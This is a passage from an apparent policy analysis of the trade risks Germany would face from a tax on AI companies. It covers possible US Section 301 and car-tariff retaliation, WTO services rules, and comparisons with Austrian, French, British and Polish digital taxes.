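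The US tariff proposal keeps to the ceiling in the EU trade deal. According to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026), the headline rates range from 20 to 40 percent, but the administration promised lower caps to partners that have made or are negotiating a deal. If the administration decided that a digital tax had broken the EU deal, it could try to remove the EU's cap.

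Germany also faces its own Section 301 investigation, which USTR (2026) opened on 18 June over what it calls the country's persistent underpayment for innovative medicines. The hearing was due on 22 September, and the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg thought American officials had left room for a settlement without tariffs. The case shows that Washington is willing to target a single EU country, although the dispute is unrelated to AI.

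A further case could concern digital policy directly. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports that Trump said on 24 July he was launching an investigation of the EU over its fines on American technology companies. The European Commission had fined Google €890 million the day before. USTR does not appear to have published a formal notice opening the case. If it does, the case would concern fines, so USTR would have to widen it or start another to include a German tax.

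Recent Section 301 cases have taken months. The forced-labour tariffs took effect about four and a half months after USTR opened its investigation, and in the excess-capacity case USTR needed more than eight months just to reach its findings. A parliament considering an AI tax would therefore probably have some warning before Section 301 tariffs took effect. But the president could raise tariffs on cars faster, because they are already subject to a Section 232 tariff. In 2025 the United States lowered its duty on European cars from 27.5 to 15 percent under the trade deal. Restoring the old rate would add $6,250 to the duty on a $50,000 car.

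No public American reaction is known so far to either Wildberger's interview or the Greens' call for an AI tax in December. USTR has nothing to investigate yet because there is no bill. Given its past statements, it would almost certainly object to a tax paid mostly by American companies.

### The WTO's rule on services

The United States could also complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under its services agreement, a member that has opened a sector to foreign suppliers must treat them no worse than its own suppliers of similar services. Even identical rules can break this requirement if they put foreign companies at a competitive disadvantage. The EU has opened its market for computer services, which probably include access to AI models. The United States could therefore challenge a tax threshold that exempted every German developer, though Germany could argue that the threshold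 depends only on size.

The agreement contains an exception for measures that help a state fairly or effectively collect direct taxes, which it defines as taxes on income or capital. Germany would find it hard to rely on this exception while arguing that the AI tax is not an income tax under its tax treaties. In practice, a WTO case is less of a threat than Section 301. The WTO's appeals body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, and the United States has preferred to act on its own findings.

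### Germany's exports and the yield of the tax

The AfD told the finance committee that the Bundestag had discussed a national digital tax between 2017 and 2021 and quickly rejected it, because Germany would have lost much more from other countries' countermeasures than the tax brought in. Germany has a lot of trade at stake, since the United States imported about $160 billion of German goods in 2024. By the earlier estimate, a 3 percent AI tax might raise $68 million to $271 million a year, and even the higher figure is less than 0.2 percent of the value of those exports.

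Germany's losses would depend on the type of retaliation. In 2020 and 2021 the United States chose limited lists of goods. To collect $271 million, a 25 percent tariff would need to cover about $1.1 billion of imports from Germany, or 0.7 percent of the total. An extra tariff of 1 percentage point on all German goods would cost $1.6 billion if trade stayed the same, almost six times the highest estimate of the tax. A 100 percent tariff would make many German products unsellable in the United States.

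These sums are not direct losses to Germany, because American importers pay the tariff. Like companies that owe a digital tax, they may pass it on to customers or press their suppliers to bear part of it. German exporters would also lose sales, and they are mostly different companies from those that buy or sell AI. Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist quoted by 冯 (2026) in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, calls this the most damaging feature of Section 301, because it moves a dispute about technology into unrelated export industries. A paper by ITIF (2026), which argues for retaliation against the EU's platform rules, lists luxury goods and vehicles.

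Retaliation could also hit service companies. If a German software company earned $10 billion a year in the United States and Washington copied the German tax at a rate of 3 percent, the company would owe $300 million, more than the highest estimate of what Germany would collect from all AI companies together.

Supporters of a digital tax can point out that Austria and France have kept theirs for more than six years, through two Section 301 findings and repeated threats, without the announced tariffs taking effect. The United Kingdom kept its tax when it made a trade deal with Trump in May 2025. Germany has no digital tax, yet it faces the same new tariffs as its neighbours and the drug-price case as well. If Washington would impose tariffs anyway, only the additional tariffs provoked by a digital tax should count as a cost of that tax.

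The Austrian and French precedents are less relevant to a new tax, because both countries introduced theirs before Trump's second term and the 2021 truce protected them for several years. In June 2026 he mainly threatened countries that were about to introduce a tax. Germany also exports far more to the United States than Austria or France does, which gives Washington more goods to target. Poland may be a closer comparison. It published its draft five weeks after the threat, and if parliament passes it on schedule, the tax will start in January, probably long before Germany has a bill.
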